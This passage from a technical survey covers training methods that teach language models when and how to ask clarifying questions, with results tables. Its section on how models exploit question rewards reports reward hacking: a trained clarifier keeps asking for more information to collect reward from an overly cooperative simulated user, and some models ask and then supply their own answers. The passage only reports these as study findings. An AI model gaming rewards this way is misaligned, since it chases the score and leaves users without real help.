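Zhang and colleagues tested a similar score in their own setting, ranking questions by how probable the expected answers became after the users' replies. Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.359, nearly matching the 0.365 it reached when they counted correct final answers instead. The gap was wider for Gemma (0.315 against 0.339) and widest for Llama 2 (0.272 against 0.328). These gaps may arise because a reply can make the right answer more probable without making the model give it. The comparison tests only the scoring rule, not STaR-GATE's repeated rounds or its training on final responses.

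### Pairing a question with an answer

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which focuses on whether to clarify or answer, a choice STaR-GATE leaves out. ACT starts from recorded conversations in which every assistant turn is labeled "clarify" or "answer". The recorded turn is the preferred response, and Gemini Ultra writes the rejected response by taking the opposite action at the same point in the conversation.

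The pairs penalise needless questions as directly as they penalise guessing. If the recorded assistant asked "Which Springfield, and what day?", the rejected response is a booking made without those details. If the traveller had already given the state and the day and the assistant booked, the rejected response is a question it didn't need to ask.

But the model in training may make mistakes that look nothing like the rejected responses in a fixed set of pairs. So at each step, ACT also samples a response from the current model, and a classifier checks whether it asks a clarifying question or gives an answer. If the action is wrong, the sampled response replaces the rejected one in the pair. If the action is right, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred response if that answer is close enough to the recorded one,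 and the rejected response if it isn't.

This last step catches useless questions. A booking bot that asks "Window or aisle?" has chosen the right action, since the request needs a question. But after the traveller replies "aisle", the bot still has to guess the state. If it guesses wrong, the exchange becomes the rejected half of the pair, and DPO lowers its probability.

Chen and colleagues tested ACT on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with plain DPO. The choice score below averages two F1 scores, one for asking and one for answering, so a model can't do well by always answering. The other columns show scores for the answers themselves.

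| Training | Examples | Choice to ask or answer | Outcome of the conversation | Answers after a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 50 | 0.690 | 0.613 | 0.435 |
| Plain DPO | 50 | 0.594 | 0.452 | 0.356 |
| ACT | 50 | 0.822 | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| Fine-tuning | 250 | 0.869 | 0.633 | 0.567 |
| Plain DPO | 250 | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.574 |
| ACT | 250 | 0.896 | 0.657 | 0.620 |

ACT helps most when data is scarce. With 50 examples, it chose between asking and answering about as well as fine-tuning did with 100 (0.823). Its answers after a clarifying question were slightly better than those of fine-tuning with 250. Plain DPO did worse than fine-tuning at both 50 and 100 examples, so contrasting pairs are not enough by themselves.

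The overall outcome improved only slightly, by 0.6 points with 50 examples and 2.4 with 250, probably in part because most turns in PACIFIC don't need a question. Gemini Ultra, prompted with ten examples, took the right action 84.5% of the time but had a choice score of only 0.494, roughly what a model would get by almost never asking.

ACT treats the recorded action as correct, which is reasonable for a dataset built around ambiguous requests but less so for ordinary logs. The players in the drawing game that Testoni and Fernández studied usually didn't ask for a missing size or position, and ACT would train a model to copy those decisions and reject a question that could have helped. Zhang and colleagues' method, by contrast, can rate a question as the best response even if no person asked it.

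The simulated user has a narrower role in ACT than in STaR-GATE. It has to answer clarifying questions coherently until the model gives an answer, and it never complains about a question or leaves the conversation.

### Scoring a turn by sampled futures

Asking for one fact and then answering is enough to book a flight, but writing an essay or a program can take many turns, most of which are neither pure questions nor final answers. Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, can score any turn. It samples several ways the conversation might continue and averages how well they go. For a response $m$ to the conversation so far, $h$, the score is

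$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f)\big]$$

where $f$ is a simulated continuation and $R$ is the reward for the whole conversation. The researchers sampled three continuations of at most two further turns for each response. The reward has three parts:

$$R = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge's rating}$$

The task score measures the result, for instance whether a program passes its tests. The second term penalizes the text that the user has to read and write. The last term is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

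Unlike the other methods, CollabLLM explicitly penalises questions, though only slightly. For coding and maths, $\lambda$ was 0.0005 per token, so a question and reply totalling 40 tokens lower the score by 0.02. If a working program scores 1 and a broken one 0, the question makes up for this penalty by raising the chance of success by two percentage points. The judge's rating may even outweigh the penalty, because engaging conversations tend to include questions. The penalty does more to discourage long guesses. A 400-token program based on a wrong assumption lowers the score by 0.2, and the user then has to read a corrected version.

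To create training data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several responses at each turn and selected among them using the scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the best responses and trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse ones. In a later "online" stage, the model being trained took part in the simulated conversations. The table compares that version with the original model, run both with and without a prompt to be proactive and ask clarifying questions.

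| Measure | Original model | With proactive prompt | CollabLLM, online DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents: word overlap with the goal (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Documents: interactivity (0–100) | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Coding: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

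Wu and colleagues report an average improvement in task results of 18.5% relative to the best baseline. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. On the 200 maths problems, 4 points is eight problems. The interactivity gains are much larger but less informative, because the scoring instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and the training reward already included a judge's rating of engagement.

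A comparison of rewards on the document task gives better evidence for looking ahead. When the researchers computed the same three-part reward right after the response, without simulating any further turns, the resulting model did worse on all three measures (overlap, length and interactivity). Longer continuations generally helped, but the researchers chose two turns to limit computation.

GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to start with vague requests, make as little effort as possible and sometimes get things wrong. For documents, it could also see the finished article that the conversation was meant to produce, so it had a fixed goal even when its requests were vague, and it could always compare a draft with that goal. Many people who ask for help with an essay haven't yet worked out what they want to write, and Wu and colleagues give such users as a reason for building the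 system. GPT-4o-mini also has the weaknesses that Naous and colleagues found in assistant models prompted to play users.

The habit of asking carried over when the researchers gave the model trained on coding questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model and 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also asked about 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6% for the original model. The gap between the two rates widened from 7 percentage points to 25, so the model had become better at recognising ambiguity. In a service where most requests are clear, though, users would notice the unnecessary questions more than this improvement.

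### CollabLLM with real users

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants from the table above, without knowing which. Participants first made rough notes on their topic, but the assistant couldn't see them. They rated the assistant from 1 to 10 every three turns and again at the end.

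CollabLLM's users rated the quality of their documents 8.50 on average. The researchers report a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This seems to be the percentage-point difference between the 56.9% of CollabLLM's users who rated their document "very good" and the 39.3% of the original model's users who did. CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% faster than the original model's users and 15.6% faster than users of the prompted version.

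The gains over the best baseline on each measure are smaller. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a summary on the company's research site, reports an advantage of 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, both on the ten-point scale, and a saving of 129 seconds. A good prompt evidently achieves much of the same effect on ratings, but it saves users less time because the prompted model often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

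The time saved is the more interesting result because it suggests that well-chosen questions can take less of a user's time than the corrections they prevent. It also comes from real people, who had no finished article to consult. But the conditions favoured an assistant that asks questions. Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 per conversation, required at least eight exchanges and told them to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. The researchers also asked participants not to paste in all their notes at once, which left the assistant more to find out. People using a free chatbot can ignore a question or close the window, and the study doesn't measure how many would.

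Even these cooperative users had some complaints. One wrote that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given. When a simulated user has to repeat a fact during training, the only penalty in the reward is a small one for the extra words.

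## Rewarding individual questions in reinforcement learning

Suppose a booking bot asks "Window or aisle?", "Which Springfield?" and "What day?", and then books the right flight. A reward for the booking alone doesn't show which question helped. CollabLLM deals with this by sampling several continuations of each turn, which takes many simulated conversations. In late 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to give each question its own reward.

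All of them build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that uses the average score of a group as its baseline. The trainer samples $G$ conversations that start from the same request, scores each one, and gives every token the model wrote in conversation $i$ the same advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

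The advantage takes the place of $r - b$ in the REINFORCE rule.

Four conversations that start with the Springfield request could go as follows. In the first, the bot asks for the state and books the right flight. In the second, it asks about the seat, then the state, and books the right flight. In the third, it asks only about the seat and books the wrong flight, and in the fourth it books the wrong flight without asking anything. If a correct booking scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the first two conversations have an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. The seat question gets +1 in the second conversation, the same as the state question, but −1 in the third, so its credit averages out to roughly zero over many samples. A reward at the end therefore gives each question credit that is noisy but right on average, and the noise gets worse as conversations get longer.

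A bonus for every question makes things worse because it can reward useless questions more than a useful one. With a bonus of 0.3, a bot that asks three useless questions and then guesses Illinois, which is right for 60% of travellers, has an expected reward of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. A bot that asks only for the state and books correctly gets 1.3. The fixed penalty for asking in the 2016 experiments on film questions discourages useless questions, but it penalises good and bad questions equally.

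### Asking a judge

Another language model can tell them apart by rating each question, as Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues did in *SpeakRL* (2025). The model they trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes its reasoning between one pair of special tokens and its question between another. The software hides the reasoning from the user, and the trainer can find the question and reward it separately.

For training data, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write 25,000 conversations based on MultiWOZ, with ambiguities added at different points. They kept only those in which clarification led to a completed task. The reward has two parts:

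$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{clarify}}$$

The format reward is 1 if the model uses both pairs of tokens correctly, with partial credit for using one. The clarification reward is 1 if Claude Sonnet 4 rates the question as relevant, specific and constructive, and 0 if the question is poor or missing. A response without a question can't get the full reward even when nothing needs clarifying, so the reward never teaches the model not to ask. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise unnecessary questions.

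They tested the model on tasks such as booking a hotel and then a restaurant, over five runs.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Turns per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 25.6 | 8.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the conversations | 28.8 | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7 | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 44.1 | 6.3 |

SpeakRL raised the task completion rate by 20.5 points over the original model and took fewer turns, so the missing penalty did no obvious harm here. But DPO came within 0.4 points of SpeakRL, a gap much smaller than the standard deviation between DPO runs (3.2). Each DPO pair contrasts a successful conversation that includes clarification with a failed one that doesn't. The reward for individual questions seems to add very little to the benefit of training on that contrast.

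The test also favoured the trained model. The test goals came from the same part of MultiWOZ as the training data. No people took part, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, judged the questions and simulated the user in the test.

### Checking questions against a rubric

A judge with a list of the missing facts can check whether a question asks for one of them, as well as rate how sensible it sounds. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, create such lists by altering complete questions. In one example, a language model shortens an exam question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain so that it mentions only a patient with chest pain. The model also writes a rubric of what it removed: the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the heart trace. In a second kind of example, the model keeps the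 facts but adds confident false claims, and the rubric lists the claims to correct.

A judge model then compares each turn with the rubric.

| The model's turn | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the rubric | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the rubric | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole rubric | 1.0 |
| Last turn: correct answer | 1.0 |
| Last turn: wrong answer | −1.0 |
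| Last turn: still asking | −2.0 |

The model loses 2 points for answering early, even if the answer is right, so it can't gain from a lucky guess. It loses 0.8 for asking which hospital the patient is in and earns 0.8 for asking about his age. As written, though, the reward counts every rubric item in the latest question, including those that an earlier question already covered. Whether it favors asking about four things at once or one at a time also depends on whether the trainer adds up rewards across turns. The broad question earns the most for a single turn, but if the rewards were added up, four narrow questions would earn 3.2 and the broad one only 1.0.

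Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on maths problems and medical exam questions. They report more accurate answers and better rubric coverage on AskBench, a benchmark they built the same way as their training data. In both training and AskBench, a language model judges the turns and plays the user, so they measured these gains with the same type of simulator they used in training.

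Researchers disagree about whether this approach scales. Zhao and colleagues say it does, because one call to a language model produces both the damaged question and its rubric. Li, Wu and Meng, whose CIGAsk method is described below, object that every training example needs its own rubric. Generating rubrics automatically makes this easy for exam questions, but a real user's vague request has no complete original to compare it with.

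### Information gain

Information gain doesn't need a list of missing facts, only the right answer. The trainer measures how probable a model considers that answer before and after the user's reply. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.80, the question has earned

$$\log_2 \frac{0.80}{0.25} \approx 1.68 \text{ bits}$$

The table shows how other questions would score from the same starting point, with invented probabilities.

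| Exchange | Probability of the right booking afterwards | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bot asks which state, and the user says Missouri | 0.80 | 1.68 bits |
| The bot asks "Window or aisle?" | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| The bot asks the user to repeat something, and the extra text distracts the model | 0.24 | −0.06 bits |
| The bot asks for the exact booking, and the user recites it | 1.00 | 2.00 bits |

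The bot earns nothing for a useless question, and it can't earn more by splitting one question into several, because the logarithms add up. Going from 0.25 to 0.50 and then to 0.80 earns 1 + 0.68 bits, the same total as going directly from 0.25 to 0.80.

The last row is a problem because asking the user for the answer scores higher than asking a good question. This may be harmless for a booking, but for a factual question, a simulated user can reveal an answer that a real user wouldn't know, as in the experiments of Zhang, Knox and Choi.

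*CLAIM* (2026) builds training data without needing a right answer. It selects the question that most reduces the entropy of the model's possible answers. However, a reply that shifts 80% of the probability to the wrong booking reduces the entropy as much as one that shifts it to the right booking.

### Information gain for agents with tools

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied the idea to customer service. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated shop and airline customers, an agent uses tools to change orders and reservations. The researchers left the agent unchanged and added a small clarifier, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, which decides after each tool call whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is

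$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x)$$

Here $G^*$ is a written description of what the customer wants, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the reply. Dividing by $L$ stops longer descriptions from producing larger rewards. If the clarifier asks nothing, the reward is zero.

Bayes' rule gives another way to read this. The customer's goal doesn't depend on the question, so apart from the division by $L$ the reward equals

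$$\log \frac{P(A \mid G^*, Q, x)}{P(A \mid Q, x)}$$

A reply is informative if this customer would give it and most others wouldn't. Almost any customer might say "yes, go ahead", so that reply provides almost no information.

In one case, a customer wants to exchange her black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. When the clarifier asks her to confirm the grey pair, the average log-probability of her goal falls from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. When it asks how she wants to pay, the average rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, which makes each token of her goal about 1.9 times as probable on average. Her reply mentions the gift card but also repeats the size and material of the old shoes, which may explain some of the increase.

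Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 2,676 decision points from shop conversations, using a variant of GRPO with eight sampled responses at each point. They then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent completed.

| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 0 |
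| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a judge of question quality | 18.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the final probability only | 15.6 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Rewarded for information gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 1.3 |

The gain in the shop tasks is about two tasks out of 115. The agent completed only 18% of tasks on average even when the customer stated everything at the start, so questions couldn't have helped much more. Averaged over five agents, the trained clarifier raised success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, a larger untrained clarifier did about as well as the trained one (39.6% against 39.7%), but it asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7.

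The judge's reward, which resembles SpeakRL's, did badly on the unfamiliar airline tasks. This is evidence against rewarding questions for how good they look, although the drop from 14.3% to 8.0% amounts to only about three tasks.

The fourth row of the table is puzzling. Removing the "before" term shouldn't matter, because all eight responses share the same context and GRPO subtracts the group's average. The gap is probably due either to chance or to a difference in how the two rewards treat responses that don't ask a question.

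These gains carried over to a new simulated user, though no human customers took part. A 14-billion-parameter model with strict instructions played the customer in training, and an 8-billion-parameter model with looser instructions played that role in the test.

The clarifier acts only after a tool call, so it can also ask too late. One customer wanted a cabin upgrade and set a $600 limit. By the time the clarifier asked whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip, the agent had already made the upgrade.

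### Freezing the model that grades the questions

Deng and colleagues used the clarifier's own probabilities to compute its reward, so that the reward would reflect what the clarifier itself learned from a reply. But those probabilities change during training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, argue that the reward then drifts along with the policy. Their method, CIGAsk, grades questions with a frozen reference model:

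$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t} \setminus u_t)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h_{\le t}$ is the conversation up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and the second term leaves out only that reply. The bot's question appears in both terms, so the bot earns nothing by including a guess in it. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, in natural-log units, and multiply it by 0.3. A rise from 0.25 to 0.80 is a gain of 1.16, which earns a reward of 0.35.

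A bot that never asks a question never receives this reward, so CIGAsk adds a bonus at the end of each conversation. The bonus depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous.

| Request | Bot asks | Bot doesn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares conversations that start from the same request, so only the difference within each row matters. Failing to ask about an ambiguous request lowers the reward by 0.6, while asking about a clear one lowers it by 0.3.

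The total reward also includes the word overlap (F1) between the bot's answer and the correct one. The trainer applies this score and the bonus to the whole conversation, as GRPO normally does. It compares the information gains separately and applies each one only to its own question, so a question that helped less than the others in its group gets a negative score for information gain.

Li, Wu and Meng fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on about 1,300 example conversations, then trained it with reinforcement learning for up to 300 steps, with GPT-4o simulating the user. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on PACIFIC, the financial dataset that Chen and colleagues also used.

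| Training | F1 | F1 after a question | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Plus information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus the final bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Plus both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The final bonus mostly determines how often the bot asks, and information gain makes the questions more useful. But the complete method asks too often. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so for every 100 requests, the bot would ask a question on about 14 that need one and 22 that don't. The same method did much better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774.

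CIGAsk reached an F1 of 0.709 on the base model that Chen and colleagues used for ACT, compared with the 0.681 reported for ACT. The evaluation procedures differed, so this small lead is uncertain. With Gemma-2-9B, CIGAsk scored 0.774, higher than the self-play method SGP (0.726) but lower than a version of SGP that had access to the ambiguity labels (0.787).

When Li, Wu and Meng replaced the frozen grader with the model in training, F1 fell to 0.607. This was below the 0.744 without any information gain, so a drifting grader was worse than none. The result is strong evidence for freezing the grader in CIGAsk, though it comes from one training run. Deng and colleagues' reward rose steadily with a changing grader, so the problem may depend on the task.

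The gains on PACIFIC were measured with GPT-4o playing the user, as it did in training. Training also depends on the simulated user giving correct replies. A 7-billion-parameter model playing the user gave replies that fitted the intended request in all eight cases the researchers checked, and the bot trained with it reached an F1 of 0.783. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only one case, and the bot's F1 was 0.677. The researchers did not test CIGAsk with people.

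### Mapping out the conversation in advance

Information gain measures a question's value by the reply it gets, but a question may also be useful because of what the bot can ask next. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, include both effects in their method, DialogGRPO. They started with 4,930 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and had language models list the goals and details in each. They then made two vague versions of each request. One leaves out only the goal, as in "Work on this article, five bullet points", and the other also leaves out most of the details.

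Before training, they build a map of possible conversations. Each point on the map is a set of facts that the assistant knows so far. At each point, a large model (GLM-5.1) proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. If different questions lead to the same set of facts, the map joins their paths. A question's reward is

$$R = Q + \alpha \min(n, \delta_{\max})$$

Here $n$ is the number of new facts in the reply, $\alpha$ sets their weight and $\delta_{\max}$ caps how many count. To compute $Q$, the method samples paths from that point on the map and averages how well the facts at the end of each path cover the user's request, minus a penalty for each further question. A question that reveals nothing gets the average $Q$ of its point minus the penalty for one turn.

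The trainer normalises the rewards at each point and weights every question by $\exp(\hat{A}/\beta)$ in an ordinary fine-tuning loss. With $\beta = 1$, a question one standard deviation above average counts 7.4 times as much as a question one standard deviation below. Because the weights are always positive, the model learns by imitating GLM-5.1's questions, mostly the better ones, although Zhang, Bao and colleagues say that this doesn't amount to copying GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 also has access to the hidden facts when it writes the questions. Copying these questions is less harmful than copying a travel agent who already knows the state, because the model learns to ask about missing facts instead of acting on them, but it could still learn to ask oddly specific questions.

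The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B. Coverage is an F1 score that compares the final answer with the goals and details in the complete request.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on the best paths | DialogGRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks if the goal is hidden | 1.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Asks if details are missing too | 2.0% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Asks if the request is complete | 1.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
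| Coverage, goal hidden | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Coverage, details missing too | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Coverage, complete request | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The model asked about most vague requests and few complete ones. Simple fine-tuning on the best paths provided most of the improvement, and the rewards for individual questions added 0.03 to 0.04 to coverage. Looking ahead improved the final answer. Without $Q$, coverage of vague requests fell by 0.06 to 0.07, though the model still collected almost as many facts per question.

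The last row suggests that not all of the gain comes from asking. On complete requests, where the model hardly ever asked, coverage rose by 0.16, slightly more than when the goal was hidden (0.15). Training must also have taught the model to write answers that score well on this measure. The gain was clearly larger (0.29) only when requests lacked details as well as the goal.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues also compared DialogGRPO with CollabLLM on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When details were missing, CollabLLM asked questions on 4.4% of requests and had a coverage of 0.37, while DialogGRPO asked on 82.0% and had a coverage of 0.49. When only the goal was hidden, CollabLLM asked on just 3.2% of requests, but its coverage was 0.59, close to DialogGRPO's 0.61. Those requests contained 77% of the facts on average, so the model could usually guess the rest. CollabLLM had trained on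 documents, code and maths rather than requests like these, which gave DialogGRPO an advantage.

GLM-5.1 simulated the user in both training and testing. The researchers also tested the trained Qwen model on two datasets it wasn't trained on, where the gains were smaller but still clear. It completed 24.7% of MultiWOZ tasks, up from 11.4%, and asked for clarification on 16.3% of ambiguous factual questions, up from 1.1%. People checked only the data, and the two graduate students who did so agreed that nearly all the vague requests needed a question. However, they could see the complete requests, which made the missing details obvious. Zhang, Bao and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit because real users may give partial answers or refuse to elaborate.

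### How models exploit question rewards

A reward for questions is useful only if the simulated user replies realistically. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with τ-bench's usual simulated customer. The clarifier soon learned to keep asking for any additional information. The cooperative customer responded by revealing the next part of its goal, so the information gain was high. The formula measured this gain correctly, but few real customers would volunteer so much.

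The researchers then had the simulated customer answer such questions with "No, that's all", which brings no reward. For the test, they went back to the looser customer, which was easier to talk to than the one in training, so the results don't show how the clarifier copes with less helpful people.

CIGAsk uses similar instructions to stop the bot from asking for the answer. GPT-4o must act as if it doesn't know the answer, give no figures from the data, and supply only the one detail the bot asked for. The cap on information gain wouldn't prevent the bot from asking for the answer outright, since a rise in probability from 0.25 to 1 is only 1.39 in natural-log units, below the limit of 2. In one PACIFIC conversation, the user asked for an operating loss without giving the year. A prompted model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk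 asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

The final bonus in CIGAsk also has a loophole, because any question about an ambiguous request earns it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus but without information gain learned to ask questions roughly as often as the full version, but its F1 after a question fell to nearly zero.

In CIGAsk's experiments, models sometimes asked a question and then supplied a plausible answer without waiting for the user, or merely restated the request. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 for a malformed question. Such failures were about twice as common without the final bonus, so rewarding the decision to ask also seems to have improved the questions.

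Packing several questions into one is harder to prevent. In DialogGRPO's simulation, a user who hears "which city and what occasion?" provides both facts, but a real traveller who gets three questions at once may answer only the first. The cap $\delta_{\max}$ only limits how much the model gains from packing. AskBench's reward is highest for a turn that covers the whole rubric. SpeakRL's questions grew steadily from around 10 tokens during training. Acikgoz and colleagues take this as a sign of richer questions, but their judge isn't given the user's reply, so it can't measure whether the extra words helped.

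## Learning from written criticism of poor responses

Rewarding individual questions requires information that real conversation logs rarely contain, such as the right answer or a list of the missing facts. These logs do contain written criticism, such as "No, Missouri, and on Friday".

A bot can learn to predict written criticism of its responses, as the self-feeding chatbot did. It can also use the criticism to write a better response, then learn to give that response on the first attempt. Both methods work well on puzzles, where a critique written for one person is just as useful for others. Corrections that reveal what a particular user wants are harder to learn from.

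### Predicting the critique

It isn't obvious that predicting a teacher's reply should make a bot better at answering questions. Weston's design for this, called forward prediction, ties the two together. His memory network reads a short story and a question, such as where Mary is, and gives each candidate answer $y_i$ a probability $p_i$. Normally it would output the most probable answer. In forward prediction, it also receives the answer $a$ that the learner actually gave, and it computes

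$$o = \sum_i p_i \left(v_i + \beta\,[a = y_i]\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for candidate $y_i$, and $\beta$ is a learned vector that the network adds only to the vector for the learner's answer. If the network gives "kitchen" a high probability and the learner said "bedroom", then $o$ contains little of $\beta$, and further layers can predict a reply that begins with "No". If the learner said "kitchen" instead, $o$ contains a lot of $\beta$, and the layers can predict a "Yes". The network therefore needs accurate values of $p_i$ to predict the teacher's replies well. After training, Weston removed the extra layers and used the original network to answer questions.

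He generated the learner's answers in advance, with 50%, 10% or 1% of them correct, and trained each method on the same dialogues. The table shows test accuracy (%) after training on 1,000 questions about the stories, when 1% of the learner's answers were correct.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Imitating every answer | Imitating rewarded answers | Forward prediction | Rewarded answers plus forward prediction |
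| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only that it is wrong | 21 | 91 | 30 | 96 |
| The right answer | 25 | 92 | 99 | 98 |
| The right answer, but no rewards for correct ones | 19 | 29 | 99 | 99 |
| The right answer, after the learner asks for help | 22 | 83 | 21 | 84 |

The most surprising result is in the third row, where forward prediction reached 99% without rewards, using data from a learner that was almost always wrong and without any indication that "yes" is better than "no". The second method has nothing to imitate without rewards.

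Forward prediction did poorly when Weston gave the methods an expert's answers to copy. It scored at most 30%, because it never learns directly from an answer, while imitation was perfect. Forward prediction also did worse when the learner often repeated the same mistake. With a learner that was right half the time and a teacher that only judged its answers, it scored 93%, but this fell to 68% when half of the wrong answers were "bathroom". A deployed bot is likely to repeat its mistakes in a similar way.

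The last row matters for a bot that asks questions because the learner responds to "No, that's not right" by asking for help, which delays the correction by one exchange. Forward prediction then failed almost completely, which Weston attributes to the longer gap between the question and the feedback. The same delay did much less damage on a larger set of questions about films. Combining forward prediction with rewarded answers was clearly the best method overall on that set. For the learner that was right half the time, its mean accuracy was 69%, compared with 52% for each of the other three methods.

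The bot's behaviour was fixed in all these experiments. Li and colleagues later let it learn from its own answers as it conversed. When it learned by imitating rewarded answers, it had to choose some answers at random, because otherwise it might never try the right answer and be rewarded for it.

### Critique prediction in large language models

Ten years after Weston, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, applied the idea to large language models. They call their approach reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), and it has two versions. In the first, feedback modelling, a judge model writes a critique $c$ of the response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model in training then learns to write the same critique:

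$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y, \text{instruction to criticise})$$

The trainer adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, so rewards still determine which answers the model should give. The model has no extra layers like Weston's. The same parameters produce answers and critiques, and any benefit has to come from what the two tasks share.

Song and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If a model solves one puzzle in a thousand, it needs on the order of a thousand attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the reward gradient. The 999 failed attempts all receive critiques, and each critique contains many tokens to learn from. Their proof assumes that the responses come from roughly the original model, so it applies only early in training.

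Suppose a booking bot learned to predict its users' replies in this way. If 60% of the people who request a flight to Springfield mean Illinois and the rest mean Missouri, the best prediction after an Illinois booking is a 60% chance of thanks and a 40% chance of a complaint that mentions Missouri. The bot would learn that such bookings often go wrong, much as Shaikh and colleagues' forecaster did, but that wouldn't make it ask which Springfield the user meant. In Weston's network, $p_i$ would be 0.6 for Illinois and 0.4 for Missouri, so the bot would book Illinois. A developer would still need to add a rule that makes the bot ask a question when the predicted chance of a complaint is high.

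### Revising with the critique

The other approach shows the critique to the model, has it write a second attempt, and trains it to produce that attempt from the original request alone. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer et al., 2023) describes an early form, called imitation from language feedback. According to Song and colleagues, this method fine-tunes the model on the second attempt only if it is better than the first. Jin and colleagues use this kind of revision for the preferred response in a preference pair.

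Learning from written criticism works only if the model can turn the critique into a better response. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of critique on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, the model still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. When the critique contained only the verdict "incorrect", the model fixed 7.1% of these questions. Adding the right final answer didn't help (6.9%). With a step-by-step critique from another model, it fixed 55.4%, even though only about 60% of those critiques were valid.

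For reasoning problems, it matters a great deal whether the critique locates the mistake, but the bot can revise a flight booking given only the word "Missouri".

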